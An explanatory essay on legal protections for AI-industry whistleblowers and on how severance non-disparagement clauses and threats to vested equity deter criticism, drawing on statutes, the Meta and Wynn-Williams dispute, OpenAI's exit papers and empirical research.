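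### Rules written for AI developers

The whistleblowers who published an open letter in June 2024 had a more basic complaint, that most legal protections cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the AI dangers that worried them were not illegal. For example, a developer may break no law by releasing a model that its own staff think could help someone make a biological weapon, at least until someone uses the model to do so.

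California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers, including OpenAI, that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only the largest projects reach. These developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and may not punish the employee for doing so.

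The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If Pratt believed that a chatbot was driving teenagers to harm themselves in separate incidents, this part of SB 53 would not protect his report, however many were harmed.

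It might not protect him in any case, because a covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who tests models for weapons knowledge, but probably not an engineer who overhears her results.

If Pratt knows about a broken rule, he can also rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so one that ignores its plan now breaks state law, and an ordinary engineer can report that. The older law may therefore protect more people than the new whistleblower section does.

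SB 53 does not specify whether "employee" includes someone who has left. A safety researcher who signs an exit agreement during her last week is still an employee, and the Act seems to forbid the developer from using that agreement to stop her reports. The Act's protection is less certain if she signs a month later, with her units at stake. A California court would have to decide whether to follow the judges who protected Terry and Delcore.

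Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors in any job who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not use a contract to make them waive these rights. The bill would fill most of the gaps in SB 53, but Congress has not passed it. The National Whistleblower Center, which lobbies for such laws, was still campaigning for it in October 2026. Unless Congress acts in its last weeks, the bill will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced.

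Britain has had a wider rule since 1999. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. It applies to settlements as well as employment contracts, and British law protects former workers too. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong, including a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if that danger is neither illegal nor catastrophic.

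British law sometimes also protects disclosures to newspapers. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must usually have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, unless she has good reason to fear that doing so would lead to retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal must also find that going to the press was reasonable. Google DeepMind's London staff, who objected to a non-disparagement clause in November 2026, could therefore ignore it when making a protected disclosure, but it could still bind them if they merely think the company is badly run. Because a tribunal decides only afterwards whether a disclosure was reasonable, few people would want to risk their savings by making one.

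The European Union reached a similar position by combining two laws. A 2019 directive protects people, including former workers, who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and a contract cannot waive its protections. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, so for about eight months people who used it could not be sure of this protection.

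Under the directive, a person who reports a breach to the authorities may go public if they take no appropriate action, usually within three months, or at once if the danger to the public is imminent. The directive covers only reports of breaches, so it does not help someone whose employer's work frightens her but complies with the AI Act. It also works through the national laws of member states, so an OpenAI employee in Dublin can use it, but one in San Francisco probably cannot, even if the model she worries about is sold in both cities.

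### Wigand and Pratt under each rule

Almost nothing on this list was available to Wigand in 1993. He could have argued that public policy voided his promise where it kept information from the Food and Drug Administration or the Justice Department, but no statute made this clear before he had to decide. When Pratt left OpenAI in San Francisco in 2024, he could have reported a fraud on investors or another suspected crime. By 2026 he could also report a breach of SB 53. It is still hard for him to safely report a danger that breaks no law unless managing such dangers was his job, and none of the American rules in the table lets him take it to a newspaper.

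| Rule | Wigand, 1993 | OpenAI leaver, 2024 | OpenAI leaver, 2026 | Who is still unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy defence | Arguable for reports to officials | Arguable | Arguable | Anyone who can't risk a lawsuit to find out |
| Discrimination law, as in Cosmair | Discrimination charges only | Same | Same | People reporting other wrongs |
| Energy Reorganization Act | No | No | No | Everyone outside the nuclear industry |
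| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, adopted in 2011 | Possible securities violations | Same | People whose concern does not involve securities law |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No, passed in 2016 | Confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking | Same | People reporting lawful dangers |
| California's older whistleblower law | No, he worked in Kentucky | Suspected lawbreaking | Same, now including breaches of SB 53 | People reporting lawful dangers |
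| SB 53's whistleblower section | No | No | Catastrophic risks, if managing them was part of the job | Other staff, and perhaps people who sign after leaving |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | No | No, still a bill | Everyone, unless Congress passes it |
| Section 43J, Britain | No | Staff in Britain | Staff in Britain | Staff elsewhere, and critics with only an opinion to offer |
| EU directive and AI Act | No | Not for breaches of the AI Act | Staff in the EU, since August | Staff elsewhere, and people reporting lawful dangers |

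## Public criticism and the enforcement of non-disparagement clauses

Joan Tully, the dismissed battery engineer, accepts $20,000 of new money from her former employer in return for promising never to disclose what she learned at work or criticise the company. She has had a month to think and a good lawyer. She can still report the battery fires to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but if she tells a newspaper, the company can sue her. She has no argument about consideration or duress, so she would have to rely mainly on the public policy defence.

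### How courts weigh a promise of silence

Under section 178 of the second Restatement of Contracts, as Garfield describes it, a judge can refuse to enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, which is rare, or if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing the term.

The Restatement lists the factors a judge weighs when deciding whether public policy makes a contract term unenforceable. In favour of enforcement, the judge considers the parties' justified expectations, what one of them would lose if the court refused, and any special public interest in upholding the term. Against it, the judge considers how firmly statutes and earlier decisions support the policy, whether refusing would advance it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely the misconduct is connected to the term. The judge may strike out one sentence of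 a contract and enforce the rest.

The Restatement does not say which public policies count, and American judges have seldom applied the doctrine broadly in cases about speech. They enforce promises to keep trade secrets but not promises to conceal crimes. They also strike down some very broad employee confidentiality agreements, but because the agreements keep people from working for competitors. Garfield cites a 1996 article by Sandra Baron and colleagues, who found no reported case in which a court refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement because the employer had no legitimate interest in hiding information of public concern.

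Little had changed two decades later. Gordon (2019) found in *Speech, Silence, and Structure* that courts refused to enforce agreements only if they concealed crimes or torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), and enforced even those if they were part of a settlement.

Garfield wants judges to treat the public's access to information as a policy in its own right, and to refuse to enforce a promise of silence when the public interest in the information outweighs any legitimate interest in enforcement. The weighing is much the same as the Restatement's, but Tully would no longer have to point to a statute or a crime. She could rely on the fact that people who own the battery would want to know about the fires.

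### A recipe, a fire and an opinion

Tully tells a reporter that the new cell contains four per cent of a certain additive. She loses under either version of the test, because the law already protects trade secrets and the figure could help a competitor but is of little use to anyone buying a battery. The case would be harder if the additive caused the fires. A judge could then let her say that an additive makes the cells burn, but still forbid her to give the recipe.

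She also says that three of the forty cells she tested in March caught fire. If the company then sold those cells and hid the defect from the Commission, it probably broke federal law, because manufacturers must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Her promise would then help conceal a wrong, and she would have a good chance of defeating enforcement even under the usual approach. But if the cells were prototypes and the company broke no rule, her only argument would be the public's interest in knowing.

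The company's best reply is that she can report the fires to the Commission, so nobody needs to read about them in a newspaper. That argument is persuasive if the agency acts, but much less so if she reported the fires a year ago, the agency did nothing and the batteries are still on sale. She should then win under Garfield's test, though a judge following the existing cases might well rule against her.

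The judge would also consider the $20,000 Tully received. Garfield accepts that when one side has already performed, refusing to enforce a contract can unfairly enrich the other. A court could deal with this by making Tully return the money. Pratt, the hypothetical OpenAI engineer, would have nothing to return, because OpenAI offered him only units he had already earned in its exit papers. A company that paid for silence therefore has a better claim to enforcement than one that threatened to withhold what an employee had already earned.

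Tully's last statement, that the company's managers are reckless, is the hardest to defend. It reveals no hidden fact, and judges are reluctant to decide which opinions the public needs to hear. The company also has a real interest in its customers' good opinion. Still, people would take her view seriously because she tested the batteries and has presumably seen something to justify it. Under the Restatement she would probably lose. Under Garfield's test, she has a better chance if she means how managers handled the fires than if she means how they behaved in meetings.

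### The case for letting people sell their silence

Tully is an adult who took legal advice and decided that $20,000 was worth more to her than talking to reporters. If courts won't enforce her promise, other companies won't pay for similar ones, and departing engineers will get less money, even those who never wanted to say anything. Companies would also have to guess which promises a judge would later uphold. The contracts scholar Arthur Corbin warned that the most confident claims about the general welfare come from "the demagogue and the ignoramus".

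Garfield replies that freedom of contract has never included the freedom to undermine important social values. No court would enforce a contract to pay a hit man, however carefully it was negotiated. Tully could consent only for herself, not for the people who buy the battery. Corbin himself went on to say that even a wise man must sometimes fight for his opinions about the public good.

Gordon describes a precedent that makes refusing to enforce non-disparagement clauses seem less radical. For about a century, American courts refused to enforce bets on elections, even though both gamblers had agreed to them, because the courts thought such bets could corrupt voting. Gordon argues that state courts could protect free expression in the same way, without relying on the Constitution.

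The objection is more serious when the silence concerns sexual harassment. Jeannie Suk Gersen, a law professor whom Gordon quotes, points out that many powerful people would rather fight an accusation than settle it without enforceable secrecy. Gordon concedes that some victims would receive less money, but answers that secret settlements let offenders continue harassing people. A victim may also want privacy for her own sake, which a court should respect. Tully's case is easier because a battery test involves nobody's privacy.

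### Why the First Amendment may not help

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, but Tully's former employer is a private company, so she would first have to show "state action", meaning that the government is responsible for the restriction. She could argue that a judge who orders her to pay for speaking is part of the government. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning for libel suits in 1964, and again in 1991 in Cohen v. Cowles Media, the case of the newspaper that named its source.

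But the newspaper still lost, by five votes to four. The Court held that a state may enforce promises under a law that applies to everyone, even a promise to keep something out of print. Gordon cites the case as part of a "state action fortress" around private contracts, although the Court found state action there. Garfield considers it unclear whether enforcing a contract of silence involves the First Amendment at all.

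Even if it does, the company can argue that Tully waived her rights when she signed. Courts do not always enforce such waivers. Ashley Overbey settled a police brutality claim against the city of Baltimore for $63,000 and promised to say almost nothing about it. When she replied to comments on a newspaper's website, the city withheld half the money. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that her promise was unenforceable because the city's reasons for wanting silence did not outweigh the public's interest in hearing about its police.

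Overbey did not have to prove state action because Baltimore is a government, but Tully would. The court's method may be more useful to her than the rest of the ruling. It weighed a signed promise against the public interest, much as Garfield recommends, and she could ask a state judge to do the same under contract law without raising the constitutional question.

### Orders to stop speaking

A company can sue for damages after an employee has spoken, or it can seek an injunction, a court order not to speak that a judge can enforce with fines or jail. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance, known as prior restraints, and usually will not issue one before trial, even against an alleged libel.

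A contract makes a company's request for a court order look more reasonable, because the company can say it wants only the silence it paid for. Garfield's examples show that courts sometimes agree. They have restrained a former employee from revealing trade secrets and a former CIA officer from publishing government secrets. A Kentucky court also put Jeffrey Wigand under a temporary order. His lawyers complained that by April 1996 it had lasted four months without any judge reviewing whether his agreement with Brown and Williamson was valid.

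Other judges have refused to issue such orders. In July 2020 a New York judge declined to block Mary Trump's book about her uncle, then president, despite a confidentiality promise in a family settlement. By then the publisher had distributed the book widely, so an order would have achieved little.

A temporary order can give a company the silence it wants while the public is paying attention, even if the company loses its case two years later. The company may also avoid court entirely, since many exit agreements send disputes to a private arbitrator.

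### What legislation protects, and what it misses

Legislators can decide in advance whether a particular kind of promise is enforceable. Garfield reports that, by September 1996, sixteen American states had banned clauses that stopped doctors in managed health plans from speaking freely to patients. No similar law protects engineers who want to warn the public, though three narrower rules may help some of them.

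The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces employees' right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In McLaren Macomb, decided in February 2023, a Michigan hospital had offered severance agreements to eleven employees it was laying off. The agreements barred them from disclosing the terms or disparaging the hospital. The Board held that merely offering an agreement with these restrictions was unlawful, because it would discourage employees from discussing their work with each other, a union or the press.

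The decision does not protect supervisors, whom the labour statute excludes, or managers, whom the courts exclude. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other people. The decision would not have protected Wigand, who had 243 staff, but it would probably protect an engineer who supervises nobody.

The legal risk of public criticism also depends on its subject. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians whose leaflets attacked their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Tully would therefore be safer telling a reporter that burning cells endangered her colleagues in the laboratory than saying they might endanger customers.

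McLaren Macomb is also a fragile precedent. It replaced a more permissive rule that the Board had adopted only in 2020. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in September 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. The Board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on the decision in February 2025. The Board lacked enough members to decide cases for almost all of that year. When it regained them in December, Republican appointees held two seats, one short of the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. One more appointment could supply the third vote, so anyone relying on the decision should check that it still stands.

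Since January 2022, California Government Code section 12964.5 has barred employers from using a separation agreement to stop employees, including managers, from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, even to a newspaper. If a non-disparagement clause restricts talk about working conditions, it must include a sentence preserving that right. Employers must also give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have just met this requirement.

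The California law is most useful to people who want to talk about harassment or discrimination. It also covers other conduct that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, although a company might argue that a fraud on its customers did not happen "in the workplace". It does not protect someone who thinks a lawful product is dangerous or a manager is reckless. Employers can still keep trade secrets and the amount of severance confidential. The law also exempts negotiated settlements of discrimination claims employees have already filed, though another California law limits secrecy in many of them.

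The narrower federal Speak Out Act, passed in December 2022, prevents courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, but only if the person signed before the dispute arose, such as on her first day at work. It may do nothing for someone who signs an exit agreement after complaining.

According to *Emily Maitlis's diary* (Maitlis, 2026), from January 2027 the British government will ban agreements that cover up harassment or discrimination. But the ban will not help the Google DeepMind staff who want to discuss the dangers of AI and therefore object to their non-disparagement clause.

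### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Since March 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, has been enforcing a non-disparagement promise that Sarah Wynn-Williams made in her severance agreement. She worked at Facebook for six years and became its director of global public policy. The company fired her in August 2017, and she signed the agreement the next month. Wynn-Williams's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit she later brought, quotes the agreement's ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company or anyone who works there. The ban is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applied only to statements made in a manner calculated to harm the company's reputation.

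Meta says she received a large severance payment, which Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts at $780,000. By her account, she had to sign before Meta would reimburse more than $300,000 in approved business expenses, some of them for Mark Zuckerberg's travel. She also had to sign to keep health cover for herself and two young children, while she still had complications from a birth that had nearly killed her.

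Both accounts could be true, since Meta may have offered substantial new money while also withholding money it owed. The new money would make it hard to argue that she got nothing for her silence, so she relies instead on duress and public policy. She says Meta has still not paid the expenses. If that is true and the agreement required it to, Meta may itself have breached the agreement.

In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses executives of sexual harassment and describes Facebook's efforts to win favour with the Chinese government. Meta went to arbitration, as the agreement provided. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that on 12 March an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled that the company would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief. He did not hear from Wynn-Williams. According to PPC Land, she alleges that Meta sent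 its notice to an email address she had not used in years.

Gowen could not stop the publisher, Macmillan, because it had not signed the agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that it would keep promoting the book. But according to PEN America, a writers' organisation that opposes the order, Gowen barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or criticising Meta, whether or not her allegations were true. Maitlis writes that when Wynn-Williams won a publishing prize in 2026, she came to Maitlis's studio and could not say what the prize was for.

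Meta is seeking damages of $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, but no arbitrator has yet awarded them. At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the reported payout. PPC Land reports that Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages and some of the book's proceeds. In March 2026, Meta asked the arbitrator now handling the main case for further sanctions of $1,500 per violation.

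*Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Meta calls the book "divorced from reality" and says an arbitrator has already ruled that it broke the agreement. Meta overstates the ruling, because Gowen's order was temporary and the main case is undecided. Wynn-Williams replies that Meta would have sued for libel if the book were false. This isn't strong evidence that the book is accurate, because a company that can win under a contract without proving falsehood has little reason to try a libel claim, which is harder to win.

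On 25 June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement. She argues that the order violates the First Amendment, and invokes a 2022 federal law that lets people alleging sexual harassment avoid arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026), filed by her lawyers, adds that Meta had publicly promised not to force harassment claims into arbitration or enforce non-disparagement agreements. Meta could answer that a general policy statement did not cancel her contract, and that much of the book is not about harassment.

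Her case shows how easily these statutes can fail to cover someone. She signed more than four years before California extended its rule to separation agreements. The Speak Out Act may not apply because much of the alleged harassment, and an internal inquiry into it, came before she signed. The labour law excludes supervisors, which probably explains why her complaint describes her as a "nominal" leader who could not use independent judgment to hire staff or approve budgets. If the court accepts that description, she can argue that the severance terms were an unfair labour practice, but her old job title will make it difficult to persuade the court.

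Her public policy argument is stronger for some parts of the book than for others. The public has a clear interest in allegations that executives harassed staff or planned to give a foreign government access to users' data, and less interest in unflattering stories about their manners. A judge applying Garfield's test could protect the serious allegations and enforce the promise for the rest, but the emergency order does not distinguish between them.

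But a judge may never decide that question. Meta told the court in August that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the payout. Under Supreme Court precedent, an arbitrator normally decides whether a whole contract is invalid, and a court intervenes only if the arbitration clause itself is defective. Presumably for that reason, her complaint challenges the clause separately. She may also have sued too late, because federal law normally allows three months to challenge an arbitration award and she sued after fifteen. She may argue that the time should run from the second arbitrator's later refusal to lift the order.

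The First Amendment claim is difficult too. Gowen is a private arbitrator whose power comes from the contract, so Sarah Wynn-Williams has less evidence of state action than someone facing a judge's order. Her argument will improve if Meta has to ask a court to enforce the award. But she lives in Britain, so that court might be British, and the First Amendment does not apply there.

The order was still in force in early December 2026, according to *The Modern Memory Hole* (Political Quarterly) and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026). On 26 November Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London to an audience of nearly a thousand. She spoke about how companies use contracts to silence people and left out what she had seen at Facebook.

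## Why a threat can silence people without being carried out

OpenAI's main defence of its exit papers was that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But former employees had to decide whether to sign, and later whether to speak, without knowing how the company would behave. OpenAI would have the same record whether the threat had silenced everyone or everyone had ignored it and the company had done nothing.

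Vox reported that most departing employees gave in. To judge how frightening the threat was, it would be more useful to know how many people kept their units after refusing to sign, or after signing and then criticising the company. If fifty people had done so, the threat couldn't have been very frightening.

### What a critic expects to lose

Pratt, the hypothetical engineer with $2 million in vested units, has signed OpenAI's release and is thinking of publishing an article about its safety practices. His expected loss from publishing depends on how likely he thinks the company is to act:

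expected loss = sum at risk × perceived chance of losing it + legal costs

Suppose he expects to spend $40,000 on lawyers. If he puts the chance of losing his units at 5 per cent, his expected loss is $100,000 plus the $40,000, or $140,000. At 30 per cent, it is $640,000. He will publish only if publishing is worth more to him than his expected loss.

With a single stern email, the company can raise Pratt's estimate of the chance that he will lose his property from 5 to 30 per cent, which adds $500,000 to his expected loss. If his estimate stayed at 5 per cent, the company would have to put another $10 million of his property at risk to add the same amount. Pratt will act on his own estimate even if a lawyer would put the true chance at 1 per cent.

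For most people the formula understates the deterrent, because it treats a 5 per cent chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000. Suppose Pratt's family has only $350,000 apart from the units. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, he would pay about $213,000 to eliminate the 5 per cent risk and just over $1 million to eliminate the 30 per cent risk.

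He also takes the risk again each time he speaks. If each public statement carries an independent 5 per cent chance that he loses the units, he has about a 40 per cent chance of losing them over ten statements. Someone who might risk one article could reasonably decide against becoming a regular critic.

Health cover differs because losing it can cost the employee far more than it costs the company to provide. Suppose it is 1993 and Joan Tully, the battery engineer, has a son whose treatment costs $15,000 a month. Her former employer is providing six months of health cover, at a cost of $9,000, and threatens to stop it if she talks about the fires. No other insurer will accept a child who is already ill, so she could face $90,000 in medical bills. If she puts the chance of that at 30 per cent, her expected loss is $27,000 before legal costs, far less than Pratt's.

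The threat may still frighten Tully more, because she would have a bill to pay at the end of the month, while Pratt would lose money he had never been able to spend. If she sued and won two years later, a court could award her what she had spent, but it could not give her son any treatment he had missed. Since 2014, American insurers have had to accept customers who are already ill, so an employer making this threat today would have less power over her, although she would still have to pay the premiums.

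### Refusals that nobody hears about

Pratt could improve his estimate by finding out what happened to others who defied the company. Suppose he holds his estimate of 30 per cent about as firmly as if he had seen ten people defy the company and three of them lose their units. If he then learns that twenty more defied it and lost nothing, his estimate falls to three in thirty, or 10 per cent. His expected loss, including legal fees, falls from $640,000 to $240,000.

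OpenAI's exit papers made this kind of learning difficult. People who signed had promised to keep the terms secret, so a former employee who criticised the company and was not punished could not explain what he had risked. People who refused to sign had made no such promise about the release, but they still had units at stake and good reason not to annoy the company while they waited to see what it would do.

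Only the company knew how every case had turned out. It could decide privately never to cancel anyone's units and still benefit from the threat, as long as the next person to leave didn't know. Its assurance in May 2024 came too late to affect the decisions of people who had already signed.

### Clauses that courts will not enforce

The best evidence that people obey terms with no legal force comes from non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor after leaving. Some American states, including California, generally refuse to enforce these clauses, but employers there still use them.

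*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Employees with non-compete clauses changed jobs less often and were more likely to go to a firm that did not compete with their old one, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They did not seem to search less or receive fewer offers, but they often gave the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

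An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), gives more detail on the size of the effect. Employees turned down about 40 per cent of competitors' offers at least partly because of their noncompete clause. Those who thought that their firm would sue and that a court would side with it were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. Those whose employer had reminded them of the clause were 39 points more likely to do so, and the apparent effect of beliefs shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for reminders. Employers may mostly remind people who are about to leave, so the reminders may not have caused the whole difference. Still, given this result, the emails in which OpenAI staff mentioned a leaver's equity look like more than routine administration.

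People also tend to assume that a clause is enforceable, whether or not it is. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that about 75 per cent of employees in states that enforce non-competes correctly think so, while about 70 per cent in states that don't wrongly think the clauses are enforceable, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. In an experiment, Prescott and Starr told employees the truth about their own clauses. This changed what people believed and what they said they would do, but some still counted an unenforceable clause as a reason not to take a new job. A lawyer's opinion that OpenAI's ban on criticism was probably void might likewise have reassured Pratt without persuading him to publish.

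The effect on speech could be stronger or weaker than the effect on job changes. Someone who breaks a non-compete clause gets a new salary, which can pay for a lawyer, while a critic usually gets nothing. But a new job is hard to hide, and a critic can sometimes speak to a reporter anonymously. The comparison is therefore closest for people who want to warn the public under their own names. Education doesn't seem to offer much protection. In the 2018 draft, about 30 per cent of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had influenced at least one decision about changing jobs. Among those with more than a bachelor's degree, the figure was 40.7 per cent.

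### When states limited non-disclosure agreements

Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020 stopped employers from using contracts to conceal certain unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) used these laws to test whether such contracts had been keeping people quiet. The researchers compared changes in millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, between the three states and the rest of the country. They also checked whether the effect was stronger in industries where more workers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

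Average ratings fell by about 6 per cent, mainly among firms whose ratings were already low, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. The complaints section of reviews grew about 8 per cent longer, while the praise section stayed the same length.

A working version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), found that reviewers also became about 20 per cent less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job titles. That suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. Worse working conditions might explain the change in ratings, but would not alone explain why reviewers hid less. The researchers attributed between 20 and 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of non-disclosure agreements.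 Some people may have become bolder because of that coverage, whether or not they knew what the new laws said.

A Glassdoor review is very different from a public warning about a dangerous product. News coverage is closer, and *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examines it for 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three states changed their laws, companies based there received 0.243 more articles per quarter than comparable companies elsewhere, or roughly one more a year. The average company in the sample received 3.9 articles a quarter, so the increase was about 6 per cent.

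The extra coverage was more negative and cited employees or anonymous sources more often. It was about subjects such as lawsuits, crime and corporate responsibility, while financial coverage did not change. The laws freed people to discuss misconduct but not trade secrets, so this pattern makes a general rise in press interest a less likely explanation. The increase was mainly in coverage of companies with many employees, where an employer would find it harder to identify the source.

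These results probably apply only partly to safety warnings at an AI company. A warning about an unreleased model may come from one of only five people who have seen the test results, and the company can easily guess which. They have more to fear than a reviewer in a workforce of thousands, so a contract may deter them more. But a law like those in the three states would help them less, because the danger they found may not be unlawful.

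Employers may also respond to the prospect of exposure. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft, studied 13 states that restricted non-disclosure agreements between 2018 and 2020. They compared the same company's sites in states with and without the new laws, and found that injuries and safety violations fell where the laws applied. They think employers improved conditions because job seekers could now find out about bad ones. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so they might respond in the same way to warnings about their workplaces. This explanation gives less reason to expect safer products, because a dangerous model may not make working conditions worse.

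### Safety complaints and the cost of losing a job

None of these studies separates the effect of money from the other reasons employees keep quiet. In a Stanford survey that deHaan and colleagues cite, employees who kept quiet feared for their reputations and job prospects, but they also feared lawsuits and losing severance.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) came closer to a direct test by studying large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly without changing what an employee knows or is allowed to say. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with regulators. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints were not all trivial. The effects came mainly from firms where retaliation seemed more likely.

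Their study is the most relevant of this research to safety warnings, because the complaints concerned physical danger and the change concerned money. But the complaints went to a government agency with the power to inspect, and unemployment benefits are small compared with $2 million in equity. Pratt's situation also differs because he has already left his job. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who know about a danger will report it whatever the consequences for themselves.

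Rewards seem to have a similar effect. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that people filed more of these suits when appeals courts made them more rewarding. The government also joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests the money had not simply attracted people with weak claims.

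### Equity without a threat

Equity can discourage employees from criticizing their company even if no contract restricts criticism, because a scandal may reduce the equity's value. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options. These options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so they become more valuable as the share price rises.

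Researchers compared 663 companies that shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with companies facing no such allegation. The accused companies granted 14 per cent more options during the alleged misreporting, Fortune (2017) reports, and their grants fell by 32 per cent after it stopped. Companies not exposed by a whistleblower had granted 78 per cent more options than those that were.

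The last figure doesn't show that the options bought anyone's silence. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, describes the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and calls for research that could rule out other explanations. For instance, a fast-growing company might grant many options and exaggerate its profits without intending the options to keep anyone quiet. The sample also leaves out companies whose misreporting nobody discovered, where silence would have been most complete.

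If Call and colleagues are right, their argument applies quite easily to AI companies. An engineer with $2 million in units loses $400,000 if a safety scandal cuts the units' value by a fifth, even if the company promises never to interfere with them. But that loss depends on the market and falls on every holder. Under OpenAI's exit papers, Pratt could lose all his equity for his own remarks, even if they didn't change the company's value.

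### People who gave up the money

Some people speak whatever they stand to lose. A sceptic could argue that money rarely decides who speaks, because anyone with something important to say will find the courage and everyone else has little to add. In the 2018 draft by Starr and colleagues, 67.4 per cent of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs. This gives the sceptic some support, though many of those people may never have had a competitor's offer to refuse.

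Jacob Coxon seems to be a good example of someone money did not stop. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a warning about unsafe AI development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had worked there for four months. His equity would have started to vest after six (Mills, *Scoop*, Axios, 2026), so he could have left with some of it if he had waited two more months.

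Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did, but his equity was unvested, so he would have lost it even if he had resigned in silence. If his first instalment had been worth $300,000, leaving in September instead of November would have cost him that amount, and giving the warning would have cost him nothing more. Pratt's $2 million has vested, so speaking could cost him all of it. Coxon's case is therefore some evidence about whether money keeps people in their jobs, but very little about whether a threat to vested equity keeps them quiet after they leave.

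Losing the equity may even have made his warning more persuasive. People sometimes dismiss talk of dangerous AI as advertising for the companies that build it, and Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, a competitor where he worked before, but a warning about the whole industry could hurt OpenAI as well.

Mills also notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for years, so their equity had presumably vested. If so, they resemble Jeffrey Wigand, who would not discuss Brown and Williamson with CBS until his severance had ended. Money may have affected when these people spoke more than whether they did, but a year's delay can matter if a company is about to release the product they are worried about.

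Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's release, is a better counterexample than Coxon because the equity he expected to lose had vested. But people who give in to a threat mostly go unnoticed, so the known refusals are a poor guide to how many others kept quiet.

Suppose 100 people leave Pratt's company with something critical to say, and the most each would give up to say it varies evenly from nothing to $1 million. If each expects to lose $140,000 by speaking, 86 of them speak. If each expects to lose $640,000, 36 do. All 36 could truthfully tell reporters that money had not stopped them, even though the larger threat had silenced 50 people who would have spoken under the smaller one.

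The threat does less harm when several people know about the same danger. If each engineer has a 64 per cent chance of keeping quiet, as in the second case, the chance that three who decide independently all keep quiet is only 26 per cent. Their decisions may not be independent, though, because the company sends them all the same papers and each may be waiting for another to speak first.

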